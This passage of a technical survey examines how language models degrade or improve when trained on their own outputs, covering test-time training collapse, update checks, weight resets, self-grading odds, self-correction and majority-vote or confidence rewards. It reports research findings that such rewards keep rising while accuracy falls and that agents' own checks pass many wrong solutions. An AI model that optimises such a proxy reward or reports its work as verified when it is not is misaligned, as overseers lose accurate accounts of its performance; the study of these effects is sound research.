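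The loss on the model's own text would therefore have improved with each update while the damage accumulated. An engineer who monitored only that loss would miss the damage, like an operator who sees a controller's error shrink but doesn't notice its gain drifting.

The direction of the updates partly explains how much harm they do. For each candidate update, Luo and colleagues compared the weight change that would best fit the model's own chunk with the one that would best fit the next human passage. The more the two opposed each other, the more harm the update did, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.79. The two directions were almost unrelated on average in healthy models, but mildly opposed after a closed loop.

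The harm differed greatly between streams, which the averages don't show. In a test with 24 recorded streams, learning from a late passage did an average of 0.75 nats of harm, but the median was only 0.006. All the passages that did more than 0.5 nats of harm came from four of the streams, so a developer who tested only a few streams could easily have missed the failure.

### How often real text has to arrive

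Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the 105 self-written chunks with real text, using a separate set of longer books. Without any real text, the harm on these books was 1.19 nats.

| Real chunks out of 105 | Placement | Longest self-written stretch, in chunks | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 105 | 100% |
| 5 | Even | 17 | 87% |
| 11 | Even | 8 | 37% |
| 21 | Even | 4 | 7% |
| 33 | Even | 3 | 6% |
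| 33 | Grouped | 12 | 60% |

The remaining harm is more closely related to the length of the longest self-written stretch than to the amount of real text. Grouping 33 real chunks into bursts left more harm than spacing 11 chunks evenly. Luo and colleagues tried only one grouped schedule, and its interval is wide (0.37 to 1.16 nats), but the difference from even spacing is clear.

This resembles persistent excitation, which requires informative data in every time window and not just in total. The link is an inference, because the theorem does not cover a model of this kind and nobody has measured which directions in its weights the real chunks constrain. It also probably explains only part of the benefit. In another experiment, the model read a human passage in every eighth position without learning from it, and its final loss was 1.57 nats lower than when the researchers skipped those positions.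 Real text in the attention window presumably brings the model's next chunk back towards normal prose. Persistent excitation cannot explain this effect because it concerns only information that reaches the parameters.

### The damaged model moved less than two healthy ones

In the simplest version of the drift account, a model gets worse as its weights move away from their starting point. Luo and colleagues tested this with four versions of the 125-million-parameter model. The table shows how far the weights moved, as a percentage of the size of the starting weights.

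| Version | Movement of the weights | Final loss on human text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Own text, updates kept | 0.86% | 6.51 |
| Own text, updates discarded | 0.50% | 3.68 |
| Frozen copy's text, updates kept | 1.39% | 3.75 |
| Human text, updates kept | 1.76% | 3.32 |

The damaged model moved farther than the control but much less than the other two, and the model that moved farthest predicted human text best. In Qwen3-4B, however, the damaged version moved 2.4%, while the version with the lower learning rate, which showed no clear damage, moved only 0.6%. Distance alone therefore does not reliably show whether a model is damaged.

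The finding does not rule out parameter drift in the engineers' sense of movement in directions the data do not constrain. A short movement in a harmful direction can do more damage than a long one in a useful direction, and the results on opposing updates suggest that this happened here. But the finding counts against weight anchors, because an anchor that held the weights within 0.86% of their starting point would have allowed all of this damage while blocking about half of the movement that learning from human text produced.

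Smaller training steps have a similar drawback. When Luo and colleagues cut each update to a sixteenth of its size, the harm fell from 1.19 to 0.39 nats, but the benefit from training on real text also fell, from 0.092 to 0.041.

### Checking each update on independent text

Luo and colleagues' repair, Settlement, tests an update before making it permanent. Let $W$ be the current weights, $\delta$ the proposed change and $q$ a passage of human text that played no part in producing $\delta$. The rule accepts the update only if

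$$L(q; W) - L(q; W + \delta) \ge 0,$$

so the changed model has to predict the passage at least as well as the current one. It tests each candidate on top of the updates it has already accepted. This matters because updates that look safe separately can be harmful together. In one experiment, all 113 updates passed when the researchers tested each against the original weights, but applying them all at once made the loss 1.09 nats worse than not learning at all.

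With Settlement, the smallest model finished within 0.07 nats of its control, compared with 3.18 nats when it kept every update. The 760-million-parameter model finished 0.02 nats below its control, compared with 1.26 nats above when it kept every update (on a different set of books from the main experiment). Both gaps with Settlement are consistent with zero.

However, Settlement achieved this mostly by rejecting updates from self-written text, accepting only 22 of 936 in the smaller model and 18 of 312 in the larger one. On human text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates and kept the full benefit of learning. But if a developer knows which text the model wrote, discarding the updates from that text takes less compute and worked slightly better, with a final loss of 3.807 nats against 3.820. Settlement was clearly better only when at least 39% of the labels marking text as real or generated were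 wrong. Surprisingly, it still worked when every label was wrong, even though it used the same labels to find its test passages.

The check is more useful for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's training examples may all come from its own actions, so sorting them by source would not identify the ones worth keeping. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Qwen3-4B bought exactly the right product in 16.0% of tasks without learning, 10.5% when it kept every update and 18.5% with Settlement, which here used the store's own score as its test. The average score, which gives partial credit, was highest when the model kept every update, so whether unchecked learning helped or hurt depends on the measure. Some goals may also have appeared in both the validation and final test sets.

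The failure was more severe in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where Luo and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model. When the model kept every update, two of three runs at each of the two update sizes completed none of the 134 unfamiliar tasks. With Settlement, every run completed at least 88%, but the model without any learning averaged 87%. The check therefore prevented severe failures, but these results don't establish that learning helped. Checking also took more attempts than the work itself, because the current model and the candidate each attempted 20 validation tasks after every 25 tasks.

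Other methods choose between updates by measuring the updated model's performance. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples from a passage and rewarded examples that helped the updated model answer questions about it. Accuracy without the passage in view rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns from the incoming text itself and chooses where in its weights to store it. For each new text, the model proposes several updates, scores the model that results from each, and keeps the best.

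### Resetting the weights

Resetting the weights to their starting values at regular intervals takes fewer resources. In Luo and colleagues' streams, a reset every eight chunks left 0.17 nats of harm, about 6% of the original, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. A reset every 32 chunks came too late and left 64% of the harm.

Resets have a longer history in image classifiers that adapt to new pictures by training on their own predictions. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on much longer sequences than earlier studies had used. Adaptation helped in the short run, but its errors accumulated, and all but one method eventually became less accurate than a classifier that did not adapt. On the medium-difficulty test, the unadapted classifier scored 17.3% and a method called ETA fell to 1.1%. When Press and colleagues used ETA's training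 objective but reset the weights every 1,000 steps, the classifier scored 38.9%.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out, though, that accuracy drops sharply after each fixed reset, and that developers have to choose an interval that may not suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead reset the classifier only when its predictions became unusually concentrated on a few classes, and only in the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to start. This improved considerably on earlier methods, especially on the hardest test. The trigger needs no outside labels, but it detects loss of variety rather than error itself. Luo and colleagues' results suggest caution about applying it to text, where repetition was a symptom but did not identify every harmful passage.

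### Agents that learn during use

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, found a similar loop within single agent tasks. Every five steps, their agents trained on recent text from the task, such as their own reasoning and actions. In failed attempts this text became repetitive early, so the agents kept training on the behaviour that had got them stuck. Giving repeated phrases less weight in training raised ALFWorld success from 50.7% to 55.7% for one model, and the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Lite from 57.8% to 62.7% for another. The agents took 1.9 times as long to run as an agent without updates.

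In this case, the distance the model moved did distinguish the two methods, but Wang and colleagues measured it in the model's outputs, not its weights. On failed tasks, the KL divergence from the original model rose above 2.0 with ordinary updates and stayed below 0.5 with the reweighting. Output divergence may therefore be a better warning sign than weight distance, although the two measurements come from different models and tasks. Wang and colleagues also restored the original weights after every task, which limited how far errors could accumulate. When Luo and colleagues applied a similar reweighting throughout their long streams, 54% of the harm remained.

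Feedback can also cause harm without changing any weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026) studied agents that keep and rewrite notes on past tasks. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. After ten rounds of revising its notes one puzzle at a time, it solved 10 of the 19. When it summarised all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. Agents that kept the original records did better than agents that had to summarise them, much as keeping old data limits model collapse.

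Agents can still benefit from updating their weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model worked through related tasks while an outside grader scored each attempt. Reinforcement learning on those scores raised average success from 28.8% to 37.0%. Keeping past attempts in the prompt instead raised it to 49.4%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.6%. But the sequences held only 21 to 44 tasks, which may be too few to reveal a failure that develops slowly.

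### What changes when the loop has a grader

Luo and colleagues' main experiments cannot show whether a self-grading loop would fail in the same way. Their models learned from every chunk, whereas a grader rejects some outputs, which can weaken or strengthen the feedback. The grader may also change during training, and freezing the generator does not block this second path for feedback. Finally, they mainly measured how well a model predicts human prose rather than how often it answers correctly.

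Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that worked on simulated shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One such run lasted a year, and its score stayed between 55 and 64 after the early rise. The model had produced all of its own training examples, so a model can stay stable while training on its own text if the grades come from outside.

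When the model judged its own attempts and could see the user's comments, its score peaked at about 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The self-judging runs also included retries and preference optimisation, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of self-judging. Nearly all the model learned was to complete a purchase. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts in their training data tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failed attempts to train on.

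Accurate grades were not always enough to prevent decline either. In another version, a separate frozen model judged each attempt from the user's reaction and accepted only clear approval. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. These runs received about two examples a day, compared with about twenty when the judge used the true outcome. Too little information in each window could again be the cause, but Kongsilp leaves this open and notes that an earlier set of runs with even fewer examples kept its gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day would help show whether the shortage of examples caused the decline.

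## When self-grading corrects errors

Kongsilp's experiments suggest that the quality of the grades largely determines whether a model gains or loses from training on its own text. Elementary probability gives the condition under which training on the answers a grader accepts raises accuracy.

### The odds rule

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its grader accepts correct answers with probability $A$ and wrong ones with probability $B$. A share $pA$ of all answers is then correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)B$ is wrong and accepted. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its new accuracy $p'$ satisfies

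$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{A}{B}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $A/B$. If accuracy starts at $p = 0.40$, with $A = 0.8$ and $B = 0.4$, the odds double each round, and accuracy rises to 0.57 after one round and 0.73 after two. With $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.6$, accuracy falls to 0.36 after one round. In the recursion $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$, the error $e_t$ is the odds of a wrong answer and the multiplier $a$ is $B/A$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

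By this rule, even a very strict grader can help. One that accepts 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones rejects most correct answers, but its ratio is 10. A grader can also be useless despite high accuracy. If 10% of the model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts 5% of answers at random judges 86% of all answers correctly, but its ratio is 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a similar condition for GRPO, the algorithm that scores each attempt against the others for the same problem. If $q$ is the probability of a wrong answer, their idealised dynamics are

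$$q' = -\eta\,\frac{A-B}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $A$ is larger than $B$, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise in the grades only slows this down. If $B$ is larger, they take over. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when $A$ exceeded $B$ and fell when $B$ exceeded $A$. Artificial noise of this kind is probably easier to tolerate than a self-grader's mistakes, which may favour the same wrong answers every time.

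In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured $A$ and $B$ for ten agents built on fairly recent models, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They compared each agent's check of its first complete solution with the official test. On average, the agents passed 90% of correct solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3. GPT-5.5 passed 92% and 50%. Its first solutions were right 49% of the time, so the rule predicts that 64% of the solutions it passed were right, which matches the measured figure. This match follows from the definitions, so it confirms that the figures are consistent but doesn't test the theory. The ratio was about 3.1 for the weakest agent and 1.8 for GPT-5.5, perhaps because a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. All the agents could run programs and read the results, so their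 judgements were not purely internal.

A ratio pooled over many tasks can also overstate the gain from training. Suppose a model gets one task right 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A grader that accepts every answer on the first task and none on the second has $A = 0.8$ and $B = 0.2$. Its ratio is 4, but it has only separated the easy task from the hard one. Training on the accepted answers would not change the odds of a correct answer on either task, except through what the model carries over from one task to the other.

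### Errors that the model and its grader share

The rule also treats $A$ and $B$ as constants. In a self-grading loop, $B$ tends to rise even if the grader's standards stay fixed, because each round removes the mistakes the grader can detect and leaves the rest.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are careless slips and 20% come from a misconception. The grader accepts 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the slips. The effect of retraining on the accepted answers then depends on how often the grader accepts answers that come from the misconception.

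| Misconception accepted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% | 73% | 88% | 94% | Above 99% |
| 80% of the time | 40% | 62% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% of the time | 40% | 59% | 61% | 58% | 38% |

The figures are the model's accuracy. In the second row, the grader does not distinguish the misconception from the truth, so accuracy stops improving once the slips are gone. In the third row, the grader slightly favors the misconception. Accuracy still rises for two rounds because $B$ starts at only 0.37, but by the end of the second round $B$ is 0.88 and the ratio has fallen below 1. A developer who tested the grader before training would have measured a ratio of 2.2 and expected steady improvement.

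Models do seem more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepted 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept 61% to 85% of its own. With $A$ at 0.8, the ratio would drop from 2 to between 1.3 and 0.94.

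The actual drop may be smaller, because $A$ can also rise. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on difficult mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct answers but only 85% of GPT-5's. It was also worse at finding errors in its own answers than in the other models'.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's original accuracy, or $0.57 - 0.40 = 0.17$ in the first example above. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the ones they were judging.

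The gain can be small even when the checker is unbiased, because a model that already checked its work while solving a problem may have little left to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the standard definition of what a round of grading can add. For a generator $f$ and a grader $g$,

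$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy or another measure of quality, $\hat u_g$ is the grade, and $w$ turns the grade into a weight. The distribution $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is $f$ with each answer's probability multiplied by its weight and then rescaled. In a self-grading loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the weights are 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the gap on a single question is the gain that the odds rule predicts. Because each question is reweighted separately, a grader's ability to distinguish easy questions from hard ones does not add to the gap.

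Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A rise from 0.40 to 0.57 gains 0.17 out of a possible 0.60, so its relative gap is about 0.28.

They measured both gaps on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers per question. With nearly every grading method, the smallest models, including the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, had no positive gap, and neither did Llama-2 7B. These models solved some problems, but their grades did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. With grading methods that had the model reason before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in pre-training.

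This trend is now mostly of historical interest. It held only for the relative gap, and it came from models released by 2024 and tested before any training to follow instructions or reason at length. In 2025, Lu and colleagues found that newer and stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, although this was the absolute gain, not the relative gap.

How much self-grading helps depends on the task at least as much as on the model. Song and colleagues found that only models with at least 70 billion parameters improved substantially on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed sudoku is, at least in theory, far easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of its answers were correct after they were reweighted by its own grades. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point for every model in the same family.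 Unlike a sum, which a model can check by recalculating, a date cannot be worked out if the model does not know it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could recall the answer, and the gap usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition and reopened the gap. So checking a fact may be easier than recalling it, but mainly when the model has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it.

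GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on real facts. It was good at both recalling and checking recent stock-market closing prices, and at neither for most lottery draws. For basketball games from around 2013, it recalled half the scores, accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. It therefore accepted correct scores nearly 7 times as often as wrong ones, but the wrong scores came from the researchers. The model would probably accept its own wrong guesses more often. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers and found almost no gap.

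When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The grader's ratio for choosing between the two is then close to 1, so a self-grading loop could not finish the update. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

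### Two equations for a closing gap

If grading a model's answers improves the model, the gap itself should change from round to round. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* describes this with two coupled equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it has just written, and $U_v$ its average uncertainty about the best of several answers, which it picks using its own grades. Uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so lower is better. With $G = U_s - U_v$, the equations are

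$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants and $\alpha > \beta$, meaning that solving improves faster than verifying. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b),$$

so the gap approaches $b/k$ exponentially. The solver's uncertainty then settles at

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\Big).$$

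For example, suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 10 and the verifier's at 6, with $k\alpha = 0.3$, $k\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. The gap of 4 shrinks to about 1.5 after five rounds and 0.5 after ten, and both uncertainties end at 4. If the verifier did not improve ($\beta = 0$), the solver would end at 6, where the verifier began. Any drop below 6 depends on the assumption that training on self-graded answers also improves the grades.

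The ceiling is very sensitive to this assumption. Raising $k\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the predicted end point from 4 to −2, which is impossible because uncertainty cannot be negative. The equations can therefore describe part of a training run, but they do not hold for every combination of constants.

The paper reports that exponential curves fitted to ten rounds of training have an $R^2$ above 0.9, so they explain more than 90% of the variation. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy on the training problems from 30% to 45% in competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% in school mathematics. A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten points.

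A bigger weakness is that the equations track confidence instead of correctness. In these experiments, uncertainty fell as accuracy rose. But in the misconception example, the model's confidence would also rise as the loop settled on the wrong answer, and the curves could look just as smooth.

In another experiment from the same paper, answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced some of the self-selected ones. Adding them all at the start, spreading them out or adding them all in the eighth round changed final accuracy by at most 2.2 points. The spacing of real text made a large difference in the test-time training experiments, but the two results are compatible because each DeepSeek-V3 answer stayed in the training set for every later round.

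### Refining an answer in context

A model can also try to correct an answer without retraining, by rereading and revising it. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong, as the results of Madaan and colleagues on school mathematics illustrate.

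Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects of a revision. If revising fixes a share $R$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $H$ of correct ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)R - pH.$$

The change is positive only while $p$ is below $R/(R+H)$. If $R$ and $H$ stayed constant, repeated revision would bring any model to that accuracy, from above or below. With selection by a grader, a constant ratio above 1 instead pushes accuracy to 1.

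Two of Zhang's results show why the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on school mathematics and spoiled 19% of its correct ones, which gives a break-even point of 65%. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The starting accuracy is low for this model, so part of the gain may have come from a second chance to write out its reasoning or format its answer. Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its errors on a yes-or-no reading test and spoiled only 5% of its correct answers, but it started at 89%, above its break-even point of 87%, and lost about one point.

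Across 29 open models and three tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-test combinations. This count is only a rough guide, because the procedure varied between combinations and some reasoning models ran out of space before they finished. On the reading test, all five revision instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least.

Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which a model can verify by substituting the values. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed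 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point. The early negative finding therefore no longer holds in general, but it still applies to many tasks.

Agents that can run their own tests improve much more. In the study by Luo and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 32% for the first complete solution to 57% for the final one, and GPT-5.5's rose from 49% to 79%. The agents nearly always checked their work, noticed about 61% of wrong solutions, and repaired about half of those they noticed. A compiler's error message is external evidence, even though the agent decides when to run the compiler and how to interpret the message.

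Training can also improve checking and repair. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a smaller model's first solutions, then trained the smaller model on those corrections. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 9 points from training on the stronger model's complete solutions. They used the official test to choose which corrections to keep, so this was not self-grading either.

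### Why the gains stall

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own accepted answers to school mathematics problems, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The rate was similar in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, so some rare correct answers were disappearing.

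Grading errors could explain this, but something similar happens without them. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write short programs that rearrange text such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of what each program should do. An interpreter then ran the program on further examples, and the model trained only on programs that got all of them right.

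| Tasks solved at least once | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46% | 68% | 38% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53% | 61.5% | 46% | 52.5% |

Training improved the model's results with 8 attempts, but the original model did better with 64 attempts in all four training runs. Averaged over those runs, the gain with 8 attempts shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones. Strozzi calls this amplification without compounding, because training made rare solutions more common but the gains did not build on each other. The evidence comes from one small model, one kind of task and two rounds of training.

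Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a loop for much longer. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered them, and a majority vote supplied the pseudo-labels. To measure what each round added, they trained a small separate model on the text of the previous round and compared how well it predicted the old and new text. Let $D_t$ be the distribution of text in round $t$ and $H$ its entropy. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, the *information gain* is

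$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1}).$$

The information gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15, while the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at each problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. In six versions of such self-training loops, the information gain dropped below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive low readings gave an average accuracy of 46%, compared with 39% without the rule.

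The measure does not assess whether the new text is correct, and it can be zero even when two rounds differ. If a distribution over three answers moves from (0.5, 0.375, 0.125) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence is 0.02 but the entropy falls by 0.08, so $C_t$ is about −0.06. A low value may therefore mean that the outputs are narrowing, not that they have stopped changing. In the misconception example, accuracy also rises, levels off and then falls, so shared grading errors may partly explain the pattern here. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to continued training on answers the model can already produce.

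### The limits of an exact checker

An exact checker has $B = 0$, so every accepted answer is correct and the loop cannot reward a shared misconception. The odds rule then predicts perfect accuracy after one round on any problem the model can solve at all. Strozzi's model fell far short of that prediction, for reasons unrelated to grading.

The most basic limit is that a checker can only accept answers the model produces. If the odds of a correct answer are zero, no multiplier can raise them, and Rad and colleagues' equation also has a fixed point where every answer is wrong. Very rare correct answers are almost as hard to learn. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, there is about an 85% chance that eight attempts will all fail, so the problem usually contributes nothing to that round of training.

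Training on one problem also changes the weights the model uses for others. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 50% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.2%. With eight attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem rises from 36% to 51%. With 64 attempts, it falls from 86% to 56%. So even when the checker makes no mistakes, training can reduce the number of problems the model solves given many attempts. Rad and colleagues also predict that the correct answer that starts out most common will eventually displace the other correct answers.

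A checker also verifies only what its tests cover. With 64 attempts, Strozzi's original model found a program that fitted the two visible examples in 79% of the easy tasks, but found one that also worked on the further examples in only 68%. A loop that checked only the visible examples would have rewarded many wrong programs.

Researchers still disagree about how far a loop can get past the first of these limits. Strozzi cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which much longer reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference policy, solved problems that the original model had never solved. Strozzi suggests that two rounds of training without any incentive to explore may have been too little. But a model can also score zero because it had too few attempts or too few problems. Strozzi's model seemed unable to solve several types of task that had only three to five examples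 in the test, but when tested on more examples, it solved between 5% and 38% of them.

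## Rewards from agreement and confidence

Many questions have no exact checker. For these, developers can reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, assuming that its frequent or confident answers are more often right. In many experiments, these rewards at first improve accuracy about as much as correct labels do. With longer training, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

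### What the rewards measure

Suppose a model writes $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt. The majority-vote reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a]\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in $y$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the terms of the odds rule, this grader accepts either all the correct answers to a problem or none of them.

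Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model gave to tokens as it wrote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several versions. Let $p_t$ be the distribution over the next token at position $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens. The entropy reward and the self-certainty reward are

$$r_{\mathrm{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad r_{\mathrm{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t),$$

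where $H$ is entropy and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94 and a self-certainty of 0.43. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) the figures are 0.17 and 2.08, so both rewards favour the second distribution. They would favour it just as much if the likeliest token were wrong. Other versions reward the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, or the product of their probabilities.

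Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. Confidence rewards work on any text.

### How a narrow lead becomes certainty

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35% of the time, with the other 25% spread thinly over many answers. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. As in the derivative example, an exact update then multiplies its odds against every rival by $e^{1/\tau}$ (He and colleagues write $\tau$ as $\beta$). If $p$ is the winner's probability before the update, its new probability is

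$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\tau}}{p\,e^{1/\tau} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, and with the latest policy as the reference in each round, the probabilities change as follows.

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Correct | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the correct answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, the first two rows would swap labels, because a tie is an unstable equilibrium and the outcome depends on which answer starts ahead.

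A small sample can get this order wrong. In this example, with 32 samples, the correct answer wins the first vote a little over a third of the time. One win raises its probability to 0.59 and cuts the wrong answer's to 0.25, after which the correct answer will probably stay ahead.

He and colleagues formalise this process in a theorem about majority-vote training. They assume that the majority answer to a problem never changes and that its probability rises in every round. That probability then converges to 1, and the probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\tau}$ each round. The final policy keeps only the solutions that lead to the initial majority answer, in their original relative proportions. This concentration of probability on what the model already favoured is called *sharpening*. He and colleagues also extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

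The theorem predicts the direction of training better than its speed, because the convergence rate applies only to the exact update. Real training usually takes one gradient step per round, which moves the model only part of the way to that update, and a probability that rises in every round could still level off below 1.

It also predicts a milder outcome than many experiments show. If the model settles on its initial majority answer to every problem, its final accuracy will equal that of its initial vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. Sharpening by itself should therefore normally make accuracy rise and then plateau, as it does in some runs. Wang and colleagues used majority-vote pseudo-labels to train two small models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, a Llama model solved about 90% of the problems its initial vote had got right, and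 a Qwen mathematics model solved nearly all of those its own initial vote had got right. Both also solved some problems their initial votes had got wrong.

### Early gains and later losses

Longer runs on larger datasets often end far below the starting accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote, with 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. With two of the sets, the peak matched the best result of training with correct labels.

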